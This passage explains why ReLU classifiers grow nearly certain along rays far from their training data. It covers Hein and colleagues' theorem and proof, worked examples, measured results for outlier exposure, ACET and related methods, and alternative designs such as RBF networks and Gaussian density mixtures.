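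Among the 54 networks in the 2025 critique, some of the best performers had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which is also the source of the test set ImageNet-OOD. This pretraining sharply raised their AUROC on that test set but hardly changed their accuracy on the normal task. Leaving a family out of the training outliers therefore doesn't guarantee that a network with large-scale pretraining has never seen it.

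## Why ReLU networks become confident along almost every ray

The outliers tested so far all had pixel values in or near the usual range. Hein and colleagues proved that scaling almost any input far enough beyond that range makes a ReLU network nearly certain of one class. Their proof uses only the form of the network, so it also applies to networks trained with CEDA, ACET or OE.

### Linear regions and the theorem

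Within one linear region, the logits are f(x) = Vx + a. The matrix V depends on the pattern of active hidden units, meaning those with a positive input, which the rectifier leaves unchanged:

V = W_{L+1} D_L W_L … D_1 W_1

Here W_l is the weight matrix of layer l, and D_l is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit in that layer and a 0 for each inactive one. Row k of V, written V_k, gives the rate at which the logit of class k changes as the input moves.

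Once the pattern is fixed, each unit's state corresponds to one linear inequality on the input, which holds on one side of a hyperplane. The linear region is the set of inputs that satisfy all N inequalities, where N is the number of hidden units. The region is an intersection of half-spaces, so it is convex, meaning the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. There are at most 2^N patterns, so the number of regions is finite. The regions together fill the input space, so some must extend to infinity.

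Theorem 3.1 of Hein and colleagues concerns a ReLU network with K logits and linear regions Q₁ to Q_R. It assumes that no region's matrix V has two identical rows. Then for almost every input x and every ε > 0, there are a factor α > 0 and a class k such that

exp(f_k(αx)) / [exp(f₁(αx)) + … + exp(f_K(αx))] ≥ 1 − ε

and for some class k the left-hand side tends to 1 as α grows.

"Almost every" is meant in the mathematical sense that any exceptions together have zero volume, so an image of uniformly random pixels has zero probability of being an exception.

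### The proof

1. The ray ends in one region. Suppose that it kept crossing from region to region forever. There are only finitely many regions, so it would eventually return to one it had left. But that region is convex and contains the whole segment between the two visits, so the ray never left it. The ray therefore crosses finitely many boundaries and then stays in one region for good.

2. In that last region, every logit is a straight line in α. Since f(αx) = αVx + a, the logit of class k is αs_k + a_k, where the slope s_k is V_k · x.

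3. One slope is almost always the largest. The slopes of classes k and m are equal only if (V_k − V_m) · x = 0. Because the two rows differ, the inputs that satisfy this equation form a hyperplane through the origin, which has zero volume. With R regions and K(K − 1)/2 pairs of classes, the number of such hyperplanes is finite, and together they still have zero volume.

4. The lead of the steepest logit grows without limit. If class k has the largest slope, its probability is

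1 / (1 + Σ exp[−α(s_k − s_m) − (a_k − a_m)])

where the sum runs over the other classes m. Each s_k − s_m is positive, so every term in the sum shrinks to zero and the probability tends to 1.

Confidence can grow even when all the slopes are negative. If two logits are −α and −2α, both fall as α increases, but the gap between them grows. The class with the largest slope may not be the most probable class at x, because the offsets a_k and the regions crossed earlier can give another class a higher logit there.

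The argument also works for rays that don't start at the origin, which for images is a completely black picture. A shifted ray x + tv starts at any input x and moves in the direction v. It is still a straight line, so it also ends in a single convex region, where the logit of class k is t(V_k · v) + V_k · x + a_k. The last two terms are constant, and the slope in t is V_k · v. For any fixed starting point, one class therefore has the largest slope for almost every direction v, and confidence tends to 1 as before. For example, adding more and more of a random pattern to a photograph of a truck eventually has the same effect on confidence as scaling up the pattern alone.

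### An example in one dimension

Consider a classifier with two classes and a single number x as input. For x ≥ 0, the gap between the logit of class 1 and that of class 2 is

g(x) = 4r(x) − 6r(x − 1) + 2r(x − 3) + 0.01r(x − 5)

where r(t) = max(0, t). The network has one hidden layer with four units, which become active at 0, 1, 3 and 5. Examples of class 1 lie around x = 1, and the training outliers lie between 3 and 5. (Examples of class 2 lie at negative x, where other units would handle them.) With two classes, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−|g|)).

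| Interval | Slope of g | Gap g(x) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 4 | rises from 0 to 4 | rises from 0.50 to 0.98 |
| 1 to 3 | −2 | falls from 4 to 0 | falls from 0.98 to 0.50 |
| 3 to 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| beyond 5 | 0.01 | 0.01(x − 5) | rises towards 1 |

This classifier assigns exactly even probabilities to all the training outliers, so it would score perfectly on any test that used them. Its confidence is still only 0.51 at x = 10, twice as far out as the most distant outlier, but it rises to 0.72 at x = 100. It reaches 0.999 near x = 696, where the gap equals ln 999, or about 6.91.

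Rashid and colleagues show the same pattern in a classifier they trained with OE on a small synthetic dataset. Its confidence drops just outside the data, as intended, but becomes high again far away.

### How far is far?

If the slope beyond x = 5 is s instead of 0.01, confidence reaches 99.9% at x = 5 + 6.91/s. A slope of 0.001 puts that point near x = 6,900, and a slope of 0.0001 puts it near x = 69,000. If the slope is negative, the network becomes certain of class 2 instead. Confidence stays at 0.5 for all x beyond 5 only if the slope is exactly zero.

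The theorem sets no minimum for the difference between the slopes and no maximum for the distance to the last boundary. A network can therefore satisfy the theorem and become overconfident just outside the range of valid images, or stay unsure on every input it is ever given. The median scaling factors that Hein and colleagues measured on trained networks range from 1.5 to 3 × 10¹⁵.

However, the leftover slopes are easy to compute for a particular network and direction. Scaling the input of a ReLU network by α gives the same result as dividing all its offsets by α, running it on the original input, and multiplying the output by α. As α grows, the divided offsets approach zero. Each logit's eventual slope along the ray is therefore its value at x with all offsets set to zero. In the example, removing the offsets turns the four units into copies of r(x), and their weights add up to 4 − 6 +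 2 + 0.01 = 0.01.

The calculation also applies to shifted rays, with the direction v as the input, because the starting point becomes negligible compared with tv as t grows. So if one class has the steepest slope in a given direction, the network's confidence in that class approaches 1 wherever the ray starts.

### What outlier training can and cannot change

The proof needs four things: finitely many convex linear regions, a softmax applied to logits that are affine on each region, inputs that can grow without limit, and a weight matrix with no identical rows in the last region the ray enters. The architecture guarantees the first two. Training moves the boundaries between regions and changes the slopes of the logits, but the result is still a ReLU network with the same number of units, so both conditions still hold. The range of possible inputs doesn't depend on training. Image pixel values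 are bounded, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to valid images.

Training on outliers can make the slopes smaller. Suppose training outliers cover a stretch of length D in a ray's last region, and the network keeps every gap between its logits within δ of zero along that stretch. Each gap is linear there and changes by at most 2δ over the stretch, so its slope is at most 2δ/D. If D is 28, the distance between an all-black and an all-white digit image, and δ is 0.1, no gap can grow by more than about 0.007 per unit of distance. Reaching 99.9% confidence would then take at least 950 units beyond the end of the stretch.

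This bound holds only if no further boundary lies beyond the outliers. In the example, the gap is exactly zero from 3 to 5, so the bound would give a slope of zero, but the fourth unit becomes active at 5 and adds a slope of 0.01. That unit is inactive on every training example and every training outlier, so its output weight doesn't affect the training loss, and gradient descent leaves the weight near its random starting value. Weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero at every step, would shrink it, but shrinking it to a tenth only makes the distance ten times as long.

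Including scaled images among the training outliers would also only move the problem farther out. A finite set of outliers is bounded, however large the scaling factors, and along almost every ray the loss has at best made the slopes beyond that set small rather than zero.

### When the slopes are exactly equal

The theorem requires that no region have identical rows, but the proof needs this only for the region the ray eventually stays in. The example violates the theorem's condition between 3 and 5, where both logits are flat and both rows are zero, yet confidence still tends to 1. Hein and colleagues similarly note that identical rows in one region invalidate the result only for inputs in that region.

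V is the product of the output weights and a matrix A, which gives the rates at which the last hidden layer's units change with the input. Two classes have identical rows in V if the difference between their output weights, multiplied by A, is zero. When A isn't zero, this requires the weights to cancel exactly, which random starting values make very unlikely. But if all units in the last hidden layer are inactive, A is zero and all rows of V are identical, whatever the output weights.

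The one-dimensional example would contain such a ray if it had only its four units. All four are inactive at negative x, so the gap would be zero and the confidence would stay at 0.5 however far x moved. In a deep network, a ray may reach a region where the whole last hidden layer is inactive, so the logits and the confidence are constant. That confidence can be above 1/K, because the offsets in the output layer can still favour some classes.

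Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine identical rows in a normally trained network unless its output is constant. It also seems impossible to them that every region extending to infinity would have identical rows unless something enforced this, and they leave open how training could enforce it. These are judgements rather than measurements, and how often real networks have inactive last layers along rays is still an open empirical question.

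The available evidence is indirect. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) reports that 7 of 30 training runs ended with all hidden units inactive, so training can produce a completely inactive layer. But these networks had only 16 hidden units and were trained only to tell handwritten 3s from 5s, and the seven inactive ones were useless as classifiers.

Larger networks can have many inactive units without losing a whole layer. In *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026), the share of inactive units in one late layer rose towards the end of training, from 14% to 24% on CIFAR-10 and from 20% to 56% on CIFAR-100. Most of these units were inactive for some classes and active for others. Even 56% is far from an entirely inactive layer, and the measurements used ordinary images rather than points along a ray.

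Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, observed that networks often become less confident as inputs become less familiar, which seems at first to contradict the theorem. Across eight datasets, with changes such as added noise or a switch from photographs to sketches, the outputs moved towards the best prediction possible without seeing the input. For a classifier, that prediction is the frequency of each class in the training data, which is an even split if the classes are equally common. In networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, unfamiliar images produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the offsets had more influence on the output.

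A weak signal can still produce high confidence if the input is scaled up far enough. In a network without offsets, multiplying the input by α multiplies every logit by α. If such a network has two classes and a logit gap of 5 on a familiar image but only 0.05 on an unfamiliar one, it reaches 99.9% confidence when the familiar image is scaled by 1.4, while the unfamiliar one must be scaled by about 138. Kang and colleagues did not test inputs scaled towards infinity, and their theoretical analysis assumes inputs of bounded length.

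When they replaced the signal at a late layer with zero, the remaining offsets produced an output close to the class frequencies. This suggests that, with balanced classes, confidence would probably be low on a ray where the last layer is inactive.

Running networks without their offsets would directly show how common these exceptional rays are. If all the logits for an image x are then exactly equal, no growing gap between logits will make the network confident along the ray through x. This test takes one pass per image, without scaling the image, though rounding errors would make very slow growth hard to distinguish from none.

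### Temperature, thresholds and a "none of these" class

After training, temperature scaling divides all logits by a constant T before the softmax, usually to make confidence on normal inputs match accuracy. This also divides the leftover slope by T, so the logit gap grows more slowly but still without limit. In the example, T = 10 moves the point of 99.9% confidence from 696 to about 6,900 and lowers the confidence at x = 1 from 0.98 to 0.60. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, show a two-class classifier that remains overconfident far from its data even with the best temperature for normal inputs.

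Rejecting inputs below a confidence threshold fails because the network's confidence on far-away inputs is above the threshold. The logit gap is 4 at x = 1 and reaches 4 again at x = 405, so any threshold low enough to accept the input at x = 1 also accepts every input beyond x = 405. With two classes, changing the temperature doesn't change which inputs get higher confidence than others.

Hein and colleagues conclude that techniques that work on a classifier's output can't identify such inputs. This holds for rules that treat higher confidence as a sign of familiarity, but a rule could also reject logit gaps that are too large. At x = 10,000 the gap is almost 100, while on the training data it never exceeds 4. Such a rule would catch the most extreme inputs but miss some nearer ones. For instance, if it accepts gaps between 3 and 4, it also accepts every x from 305 to 405.

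Another option is to add an extra class, "none of these", and train the network to choose it for outliers. High confidence far from the data would then be desirable, as long as it was confidence in the extra class. But the theorem now applies to K + 1 logits and doesn't determine which of them has the steepest slope. Rashid and colleagues point out that the network is therefore not guaranteed to choose the extra class far from the data.

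This can fail if, for example, g(x) is still the logit of class 1, zero is that of class 2, and the extra class has the logit 5r(x − 2) − 5r(x − 3). The extra class's logit is zero up to x = 2, rises to 5 at x = 3 and stays there. The extra class has a probability of 0.99 on the training outliers, and class 1 still has 0.96 at x = 1. Beyond x = 5, however, the logit of class 1 keeps growing at 0.01 per unit and overtakes that of the extra class at x = 505. Near x = 1,196, class 1 has a probability of 0.999. If the extra class's logit also kept growing, at 0.02 per unit, it would stay above that of class 1, and the training loss would be the same.

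### Other measures of uncertainty

Confidence is only one way to express how unsure a classifier is. Another is to train several networks, or to sample several versions of one, and see how far they disagree. Ulmer and Cinà (2021), in *Know Your Limits*, extended the analysis to four measures:

- the largest class probability;
- the variance of each class's probability across the networks, averaged over the classes;
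- the entropy of the average prediction, which is highest for an even split;
- the mutual information, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions, and which is high when networks are individually certain but disagree.

Their theorem concerns what happens when one feature of the input grows without limit and the others stay fixed. A typical example is a patient record with one absurdly high laboratory value. The input then moves along a shifted ray parallel to a coordinate axis. Hein and colleagues' result doesn't settle this case, because there are only finitely many axes and they could all be among the exceptions.

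Ulmer and Cinà therefore state their conditions on V directly. If each network's V has no zero entries in the region where the ray ends, all four measures converge to fixed values. For a single network, they prove that confidence tends to 1 if the column of V for the growing feature has no duplicate entries. These entries are the slopes of the logits along the ray, so if they all differ, no two logits can tie for the steepest slope.

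An ensemble's uncertainty can level off at a high value as well as a low one. Suppose two networks sort inputs into two classes, and each becomes certain far from the data. If they choose the same class, the variance, entropy and mutual information all tend to zero, which wrongly indicates complete certainty. If they choose different classes, the average prediction tends to an even split. The entropy and mutual information then tend to ln 2, their maximum for two classes, and the variance tends to 0.25. An ensemble can therefore flag a distant input if its members happen to disagree there, but moving the input further away doesn't make them disagree more.

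The probabilities converge along the ray even if V has zero entries, because the logits are linear in the last region and the softmax of linear functions always has a limit. But the paper's formal claim is that the gradient of the class probabilities tends to zero, so that small changes to any feature stop mattering, and requiring V to have no zero entries doesn't guarantee this. If the logits are x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 2x₂, V has no zero entries, but increasing x₁ leaves the gap between the logits at x₂. Small changes to x₂ therefore continue to affect the probabilities however large x₁ becomes. The proof in the paper's appendix doesn't account for such ties, because it takes one logit to infinity without ruling out that another grows at the same rate. Requiring one logit to have a larger slope than all the others would fix this.

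Ulmer and Cinà illustrate the result on a two-dimensional dataset whose classes form interlocking crescents. Most combinations of model and measure produced large open-ended areas of constant uncertainty, except along the boundaries between the classes. These areas were less apparent in an ensemble whose training encourages its members to differ. For one classifier, about 6.3% of the plotted points had a matrix V with a zero entry, and all of them were in a single region. The researchers expect their condition to fail rarely in practice, but a two-dimensional toy problem is weak evidence about image classifiers.

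Averaging over a continuous range of networks can put the fixed level below 1. Kristiadi and colleagues showed this in 2020 for two classes, with a Gaussian distribution over the weights. Far from the data, the average logit gap and its standard deviation both grow in proportion to the distance, so their ratio approaches a constant. If the average equals the standard deviation, for example, Kristiadi and colleagues' approximation gives a limiting confidence of about 0.83. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) notes that this limit is below 1 but not necessarily at the ideal of one half.

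Ulmer and Cinà's argument applies only when a feature can grow without limit, so it doesn't cover categorical features such as blood type. They also leave open whether it extends to GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU that is common in language models and behaves like ReLU for very large inputs.

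## Measured confidence on inputs scaled far from the data

The theorem shows that a ReLU network's confidence approaches 1 along almost every ray, but how far out this happens has to be measured. Hein and colleagues took an image x with pixels drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, without the blur they applied to their training noise. They looked for the smallest factor α ≥ 1 at which the classifier gave αx a confidence of 99.9%. The table gives the median factor over 10,000 trials.

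| Task | Ordinary training | ACET |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 49.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 |

The ordinary digit classifier becomes nearly certain at a scaling factor of 1.5, where inputs are only slightly outside the valid range. A third of the pixels exceed 1, and none exceeds 1.5. ACET raises the factor needed for near-certainty beyond practical reach on MNIST, more than fivefold on CIFAR-10, and less than twofold on SVHN.

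On CIFAR-100, ACET does not change the median, even though this network's confidence was at or near the ideal on both new samples of the training noise and adversarial noise. A network can therefore have low confidence throughout the neighbourhood of the training outliers and show no improvement farther out.

### What the factors suggest about the slopes

With ten classes, 99.9% confidence requires the highest logit to exceed the next by 6.9 if only one other class has appreciable probability, or by 9.1 if the other nine tie. If this gap grows in proportion to the scaling factor α, its growth per unit of α is roughly a typical gap of 8 divided by the median α at which confidence reaches 99.9%. By this estimate, ACET lowered the growth rate from about 1.0 to 0.18 on CIFAR-10, from 0.28 to 0.16 on SVHN, and from about 5 to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ on MNIST. These rates are inferred from the medians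 because Hein and colleagues did not measure slopes.

ACET might instead have delayed the growth without slowing it. If the CIFAR-10 logits stayed level up to α = 37 and then separated as fast as in the ordinary network, the median would also be about 45. Measuring α at two confidence levels would show which happened. Going from 95% to 99.9% requires the lead to grow by about 4, which would take 22 units of α if growth were slowed to a rate of 0.18, but only 4 units if it were delayed and then proceeded at a rate of 1.0.

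The MNIST figure is too extreme to come from weights of ordinary size cancelling out. Neural networks usually run on 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits, so imperfect cancellation would leave a slope far larger than 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. More probably, the signal reaching the output layer is close to zero along these rays, which would happen if almost every unit in the last hidden layer were inactive. The signal can't be exactly zero on all of them, because Hein and colleagues report that scaling always eventually produced an overconfident prediction.

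Noise may produce only weak signals in a network even without outlier training. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the weight matrices, which overlap less with the representations of unfamiliar inputs than with those of training inputs. But scaling up the input compensates for a weak signal, and the ordinary networks for colour images needed scaling factors of only 8 to 28.

### Valid images have bounded pixel values

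Image files usually store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 brings them into the range from 0 to 1. Noise scaled by a factor of 45 has values up to 45, far outside the range of valid images. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that arbitrarily high confidence requires an unbounded domain, so their theorem doesn't directly apply to images. Valid images with d pixel values form the box [0,1]^d. Every ray leaves this box after a finite distance, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that confidence approaches 1 before then. A program could also check the range of the pixel values and reject the scaled inputs before classification.

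A classifier can be overconfident inside the box whether or not the theorem applies there. To test this, Hein and colleagues projected the scaled noise back into the box by replacing every value above 1 with 1, then counted how many of the resulting images had a confidence above 95%.

After scaling by α and clipping, a pixel value is below 1 only if it started below 1/α. The middle column below uses this to estimate the share of pixel values that equal 1 at the median α. Each cell gives the value for ordinary training first, then for ACET.

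| Task | Estimated share of values equal to 1 | Images with confidence above 95% |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 33% / 100% | 98.7% / 0.0% |
| SVHN | 96% / 98% | 99.9% / 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 88% / 98% | 99.9% / 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 90% / 90% | 99.8% / 0.0% |

ACET helped on every task, but the two networks were tested on different clipped images because their scaling factors differed. On MNIST, a factor of 3 × 10¹⁵ turns practically any noise image completely white, so at least half of the ACET trials used the same white image. The ordinary classifier was tested on noise with a third of its pixels at the maximum. Clipping at the same α for both networks would be fairer.

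On CIFAR-100, ACET cut the overconfident share from 99.8% to zero among valid images that lie in roughly the same directions as the scaled ones. But the median scaling factor needed to produce high confidence outside the valid pixel range was 9.9 both with and without ACET. For a system that accepts only valid images, the first result matters more.

The house-number classifier can be highly confident even on inputs inside the box. ACET had lowered its confidence on adversarial noise almost to the ideal, but the classifier still gave half of the clipped images more than 95% confidence. These images are almost entirely white with a few darker specks. Training noise has both dark and light blotches, and wherever a blotch is darker than 0.7, the range that ACET searches does not reach white, so clipped noise is effectively another unseen outlier family for this classifier.

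### Inputs without a fixed limit

Other kinds of data can range far beyond the values seen in training. Suppose a classifier uses room temperatures between 15 and 25 °C, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If a faulty sensor reports 850 °C, the classifier receives the value 83.5. The sensor has some physical limit, but that limit may be too far from the training range to help. Financial tables, laboratory results and features computed by another network may have no fixed limit unless the program clips them.

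In *Posterior Network*, Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020) rescaled each column of their tabular data using the smallest and largest training values, so a test value could fall outside the range from 0 to 1. They suggest this as one reason their comparison methods struggled with tabular data. On measurements from electric motors, for example, a network trained to be unsure on uniform noise detected two omitted classes no better than an ensemble trained without outliers. That test didn't deliberately scale the outliers, so it is only indirect evidence of how distance affects confidence.

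Images can also leave their usual range if someone forgets to divide the pixel values by 255. Charpentier and colleagues tested this mistake on Prior Networks, which output a positive number for each class, similar to a count of examples. Each class's probability is its share of the total. The training target for an outlier is a count of 1 for every class, which makes all classes equally likely. For most of these networks, the training outliers were uniform noise that covered the full range of valid pixel values but nothing beyond it.

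The researchers measured AUPR with normal images as the positives and confidence as the score, so higher is better. For a simple convolutional CIFAR-10 network, AUPR on house numbers was 67.1% with correctly scaled pixels and 17.8% with pixels from 0 to 255. The second figure is probably the lowest possible in this test. The researchers reserved a fifth of the data, or 12,000 CIFAR-10 images, for testing. If the outliers were the 26,032 images of the standard house-number test set, the minimum AUPR would be 17.8%, which a network would reach only if it were more confident about every house number than about any normal image.

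The digit classifiers provide a more informative comparison, because one of them had pictures of clothing as its training outliers instead of noise:

| Training outliers | Test outliers | Values from 0 to 1 | Values from 0 to 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | Clothing | 78.5% | 9.5% |
| Uniform noise | Japanese characters | 60.8% | 9.4% |
| Clothing | Clothing | 100.0% | 89.0% |
| Clothing | Japanese characters | 78.1% | 9.1% |

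The last row ranks images by their total count instead of their confidence. After training on clothing, the network still detected most clothing at 255 times the usual brightness. It failed on Japanese characters at that brightness, though it had detected many of them at normal brightness.

A plausible explanation is that training on clothing flattened the logits along rays through clothing, leaving slopes too small to raise confidence much even when inputs were scaled by 255. Rays through handwritten characters enter other linear regions, where the penalty had less effect on the slopes. If so, learned low confidence can extend far outwards in directions that the training outliers cover, but hardly at all sideways to other families. The experiment stops at 255, so it doesn't show whether confidence on clothing rises farther out, as one would expect from the theorem.

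Some tasks require inputs outside the training range. Hoffmann and Klein (2026), in *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, predict whether a person will be cognitively normal, mildly impaired or ill with Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan, its date and the person's earlier records. The scan stays within the usual range, but the date keeps increasing. The training data come from 2005 to 2008 and the later tests use scans from 2016 to 2025, so a range check would reject the predictions the model is meant to make.

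Hoffmann and Klein extend the theorem to inputs in which only part grows. The fixed part adds a constant offset to the first layer. The network is then a ReLU network whose only input is the growing part, so the original theorem applies.

However, their corollary assumes only that the full matrix V has no identical rows, and it needs a stronger condition. Suppose one logit depends on the scan alone and the other is always zero. The rows of V differ, but changing the date doesn't affect confidence. The logits must also have different slopes with respect to the date, which is close to the condition that Ulmer and Cinà use for a single growing feature. A network that has learned to use the date probably meets this condition, though nothing guarantees it.

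According to Hoffmann and Klein, models tested on synthetic and real data become nearly certain just a few years beyond a person's recorded history. This is consistent with the mathematics. If one class's logit lead grows by 1 per year from zero, confidence reaches 99.9% after seven or eight years, and the later scans begin eight years after the training period. These models were trained without outliers, so the result shows that near-certainty can arise close to the training data, but not whether training on outliers would help.

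### Outlier Exposure at a fixed distance

The α-scaling test included ACET but not OE. Rashid and colleagues tested OE and several related methods, using 300,000 assorted real images as training outliers. They created far-away inputs in two ways, both starting with a uniform-noise image u. For the ray test, they multiplied u by 10,000. For the random-direction test, they added 10,000v to u, where v is a random vector of length 1.

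The two tests differ in distance and pixel values as well as direction. For a 32×32 colour image, the ray test ends about 320,000 units from the origin, and the random-direction test ends about 10,000 units from it. In the ray test, all pixels are positive, with values in the thousands. In the random-direction test, about half of the pixels become negative, and a typical pixel changes by about 180.

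The table gives FPR95, the percentage of far-away inputs that the detector accepts as normal, averaged over five training runs. Each cell lists the ray test result first, then the random-direction result.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100.0 / 99.9 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 99.4 / 99.8 | 100.0 / 99.7 | 100.0 / 100.0 |
| OE from scratch | 56.6 / 99.8 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 99.4 / 85.4 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 |
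| OE fine-tuning | 99.0 / 99.5 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 99.3 / 93.1 | 100.0 / 99.5 | 100.0 / 100.0 |
| DOE fine-tuning | 56.8 / 99.8 | 99.6 / 100.0 | 99.9 / 99.3 | 100.0 / 99.6 | 100.0 / 100.0 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 100.0 / 100.0 | 38.4 / 81.6 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 |
| "None" class | 0.0 / 99.9 | 53.5 / 100.0 | 80.0 / 80.0 | 20.0 / 40.0 | 20.0 / 20.0 |

For ordinary training on SVHN, the paper's appendix gives 92.8% in random directions instead of 99.8%. With the lower figure, OE's 85.4% is hardly an improvement, especially since its error bar is ±7.6.

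OE trained from scratch fails on almost all inputs scaled far from the data, although the same networks do well on ordinary outliers. On six families of valid images, the CIFAR-10 network trained with OE had an average FPR95 of 11.7%, compared with 51.1% for ordinary training. It accepted no uniform noise images at the normal scale, but accepted all of them once they were multiplied by 10,000. The training outliers were real images, so OE had generalised perfectly to unseen noise within the valid pixel range, and the scaling alone caused the failure.

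The only partial success was on MNIST rays, where the outcome evidently depended on the training run (the error bar was ±19.6). In random directions, OE's AUROC on MNIST was 0.015, about the same as the 0.012 from ordinary training. An AUROC this close to zero means the classifier was more confident about the far-away inputs than about nearly all real digits.

DOE, or distributional-agnostic outlier exposure, is a worst-case variant of OE that generates harder outliers by perturbing the model, then applies OE's penalty to them. On MNIST rays it did better than OE fine-tuning, with an FPR95 of 56.8% against 99.0%, though its error bar was ±18.1. In every other test it accepted more than 99% of the far-away inputs. Harder training outliers did help on ordinary CIFAR-10 outliers, where DOE lowered the average FPR95 from 20.0% to 15.1%.

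Energy fine-tuning penalises normal images whose energy is too high and outliers whose energy is too low. Far along a ray, the energy is approximately minus the largest logit. If any logit rises along the ray, the energy falls without limit and the input looks increasingly normal. If all logits fall, the energy rises and the input looks increasingly unfamiliar. This may explain why energy fine-tuning partly succeeded on Fashion-MNIST, but Rashid and colleagues did not report the logits' slopes along the rays.

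### Chance results with a "none" class

A network with an additional "none" class has low FPR95 if it assigns far-away inputs to that class. The theorem allows this but doesn't determine which class has the highest logit. On MNIST, "none" had the highest logit on every ray through noise but in almost no random direction. This may be because the training outliers, like the rays through noise, had only positive pixel values. Training would then have affected the slope of the "none" logit in those directions, but not in random directions, where half of the pixels are negative.

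The error bars suggest that each training run either accepts every far-away input or rejects them all. On CIFAR-10 rays, the FPR95 is 20.0% ± 20.0, which is the mean and standard error that five runs would give if one accepted every far-away input and the other four accepted none. Two failed runs would give 40.0% ± 24.5, the value reported for random directions on CIFAR-10, and four would give 80.0% ± 20.0, the value reported for both tests on SVHN. The tables don't include individual results, but such exact matches are unlikely to be a coincidence.

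A run would behave this way if the same class had the steepest slope for nearly every test input. That is plausible on rays through uniform noise, since these images have the same average brightness and point in broadly similar directions. Random directions are nearly perpendicular to one another, but a convolutional network may still process them alike because each is patternless noise. With only five all-or-nothing runs per task, the difference between 20% and 40% is a single network, which is weak evidence about which tasks are safer for a "none" class.

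### Ranking, distance and scaled training outliers

FPR95 measures ranking, so 100% for OE means that every far-away input gets confidence above the threshold that accepts 95% of normal images, but not how high that confidence is. Near-certainty is likely at such distances, but Hein and colleagues' α measures this more directly. For the "none" class, the score is the probability of that class, so an FPR95 of zero means that the model rejects the far-away inputs rather than splitting its confidence evenly over the original classes.

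Rashid and colleagues did not test ACET. The earlier medians suggest that it would also fail their ray test on SVHN and both CIFAR tasks, since half of the noise images had reached 99.9% confidence by a scaling factor of 50. Its digit classifier might pass, because if the lead grows by only 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per unit of α, it is still negligible at α = 10,000. These predictions are for Hein and colleagues' networks, and a new training run could produce different slopes.

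Adding scaled noise to the training outliers would be a natural next experiment. Suppose a two-class network learns to keep the gap between its logits within 0.01 of zero for noise scaled by a factor α between 500 and 1,000. If a ray crosses no boundary between linear regions after α = 500, the gap can change by at most 0.00004 per unit of α. Confidence would then be at most 59% at α = 10,000, so the network would probably pass a test at that distance. But confidence could reach 99.9% as early as about α = 173,000, or much sooner if the ray crosses another boundary after α = 1,000. A search for the smallest α that gives 99.9% confidence could find that point, but a test at a fixed α of 10,000 would miss it.

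## Network designs that keep confidence low far from the data

A ReLU network is still a ReLU network after any outlier training, so Hein and colleagues concluded that preventing overconfidence far from the data requires a different architecture. The designs below accept inputs of any size and change how the network turns them into probabilities.

### Logits that fade with distance

Hein and colleagues also proved a positive result, for radial basis function (RBF) networks. An RBF network compares an input x with each of the N training examples x₁ to x_N, and its logits are

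f_k(x) = Σ α_kl exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²)

where the sum runs over the training examples, the weights α_kl are learned, and γ sets how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. This removes the premise that the logits are affine on each region. Far from all the examples, every term is close to zero, so all the logits are nearly equal.

Their Theorem 3.2 gives a distance at which this happens. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training example, and let A be the largest value of Σ |α_jl − α_kl| for any two classes j and k. If

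r² ≥ (1/γ) log[A / log(1 + Kε)]

then every class has a probability between 1/K − ε and 1/K + ε. The proof is short. Each exponential is at most exp(−γr²), so no gap between two logits exceeds A exp(−γr²). The distance condition keeps that below log(1 + Kε), and with gaps this small no probability can exceed (1 + Kε)/K.

With ten classes, A = 1,000 and γ = 0.1, a confidence of at most 0.11 corresponds to ε = 0.01 and requires a distance r of at least 9.6. Making A a thousand times larger raises this minimum only to 12.7, because A appears inside a logarithm. The result is more sensitive to γ. With γ = 0.01 and the original A, the minimum is 30.4, which is greater than the distance between any two digit images, so the guarantee would not cover any valid image. A larger γ brings the guarantee closer to the data, but it also lowers the network's confidence on new digits that aren't near-copies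 of training digits.

The guarantee holds in every direction and requires no training outliers, but it depends on the formula having no class offsets. If each logit also included a constant, the probabilities far from the data would approach values set by those constants. Hein and colleagues called finding a similar result for a class of neural networks a very important open problem.

### Gaussian densities beside a ReLU classifier

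In *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, Meinke and Hein (2019) keep the ReLU classifier and add two density estimates. Their method, Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU), uses the same mixture as the ideal OE solution, a weighted average of the class probabilities p(y|x) and an even split between the classes. OE trains a single network to approximate this mixture, whereas CCU computes the weight w(x) explicitly from p_in, p_out and λ, modelling each density as a sum of 100 Gaussians. The ReLU classifier supplies p(y|x) and may still give high confidence far from the data, but its output has almost no weight there. The final probabilities are no longer a softmax of affine logits, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

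The proof requires every outlier Gaussian to be wider than every in-distribution Gaussian. Suppose there is one of each, with the same centre and with widths θ and σ. In n dimensions, the ratio of the densities at distance r from the centre is

p_in/p_out = (θ/σ)ⁿ exp[−(r²/2)(1/σ² − 1/θ²)]

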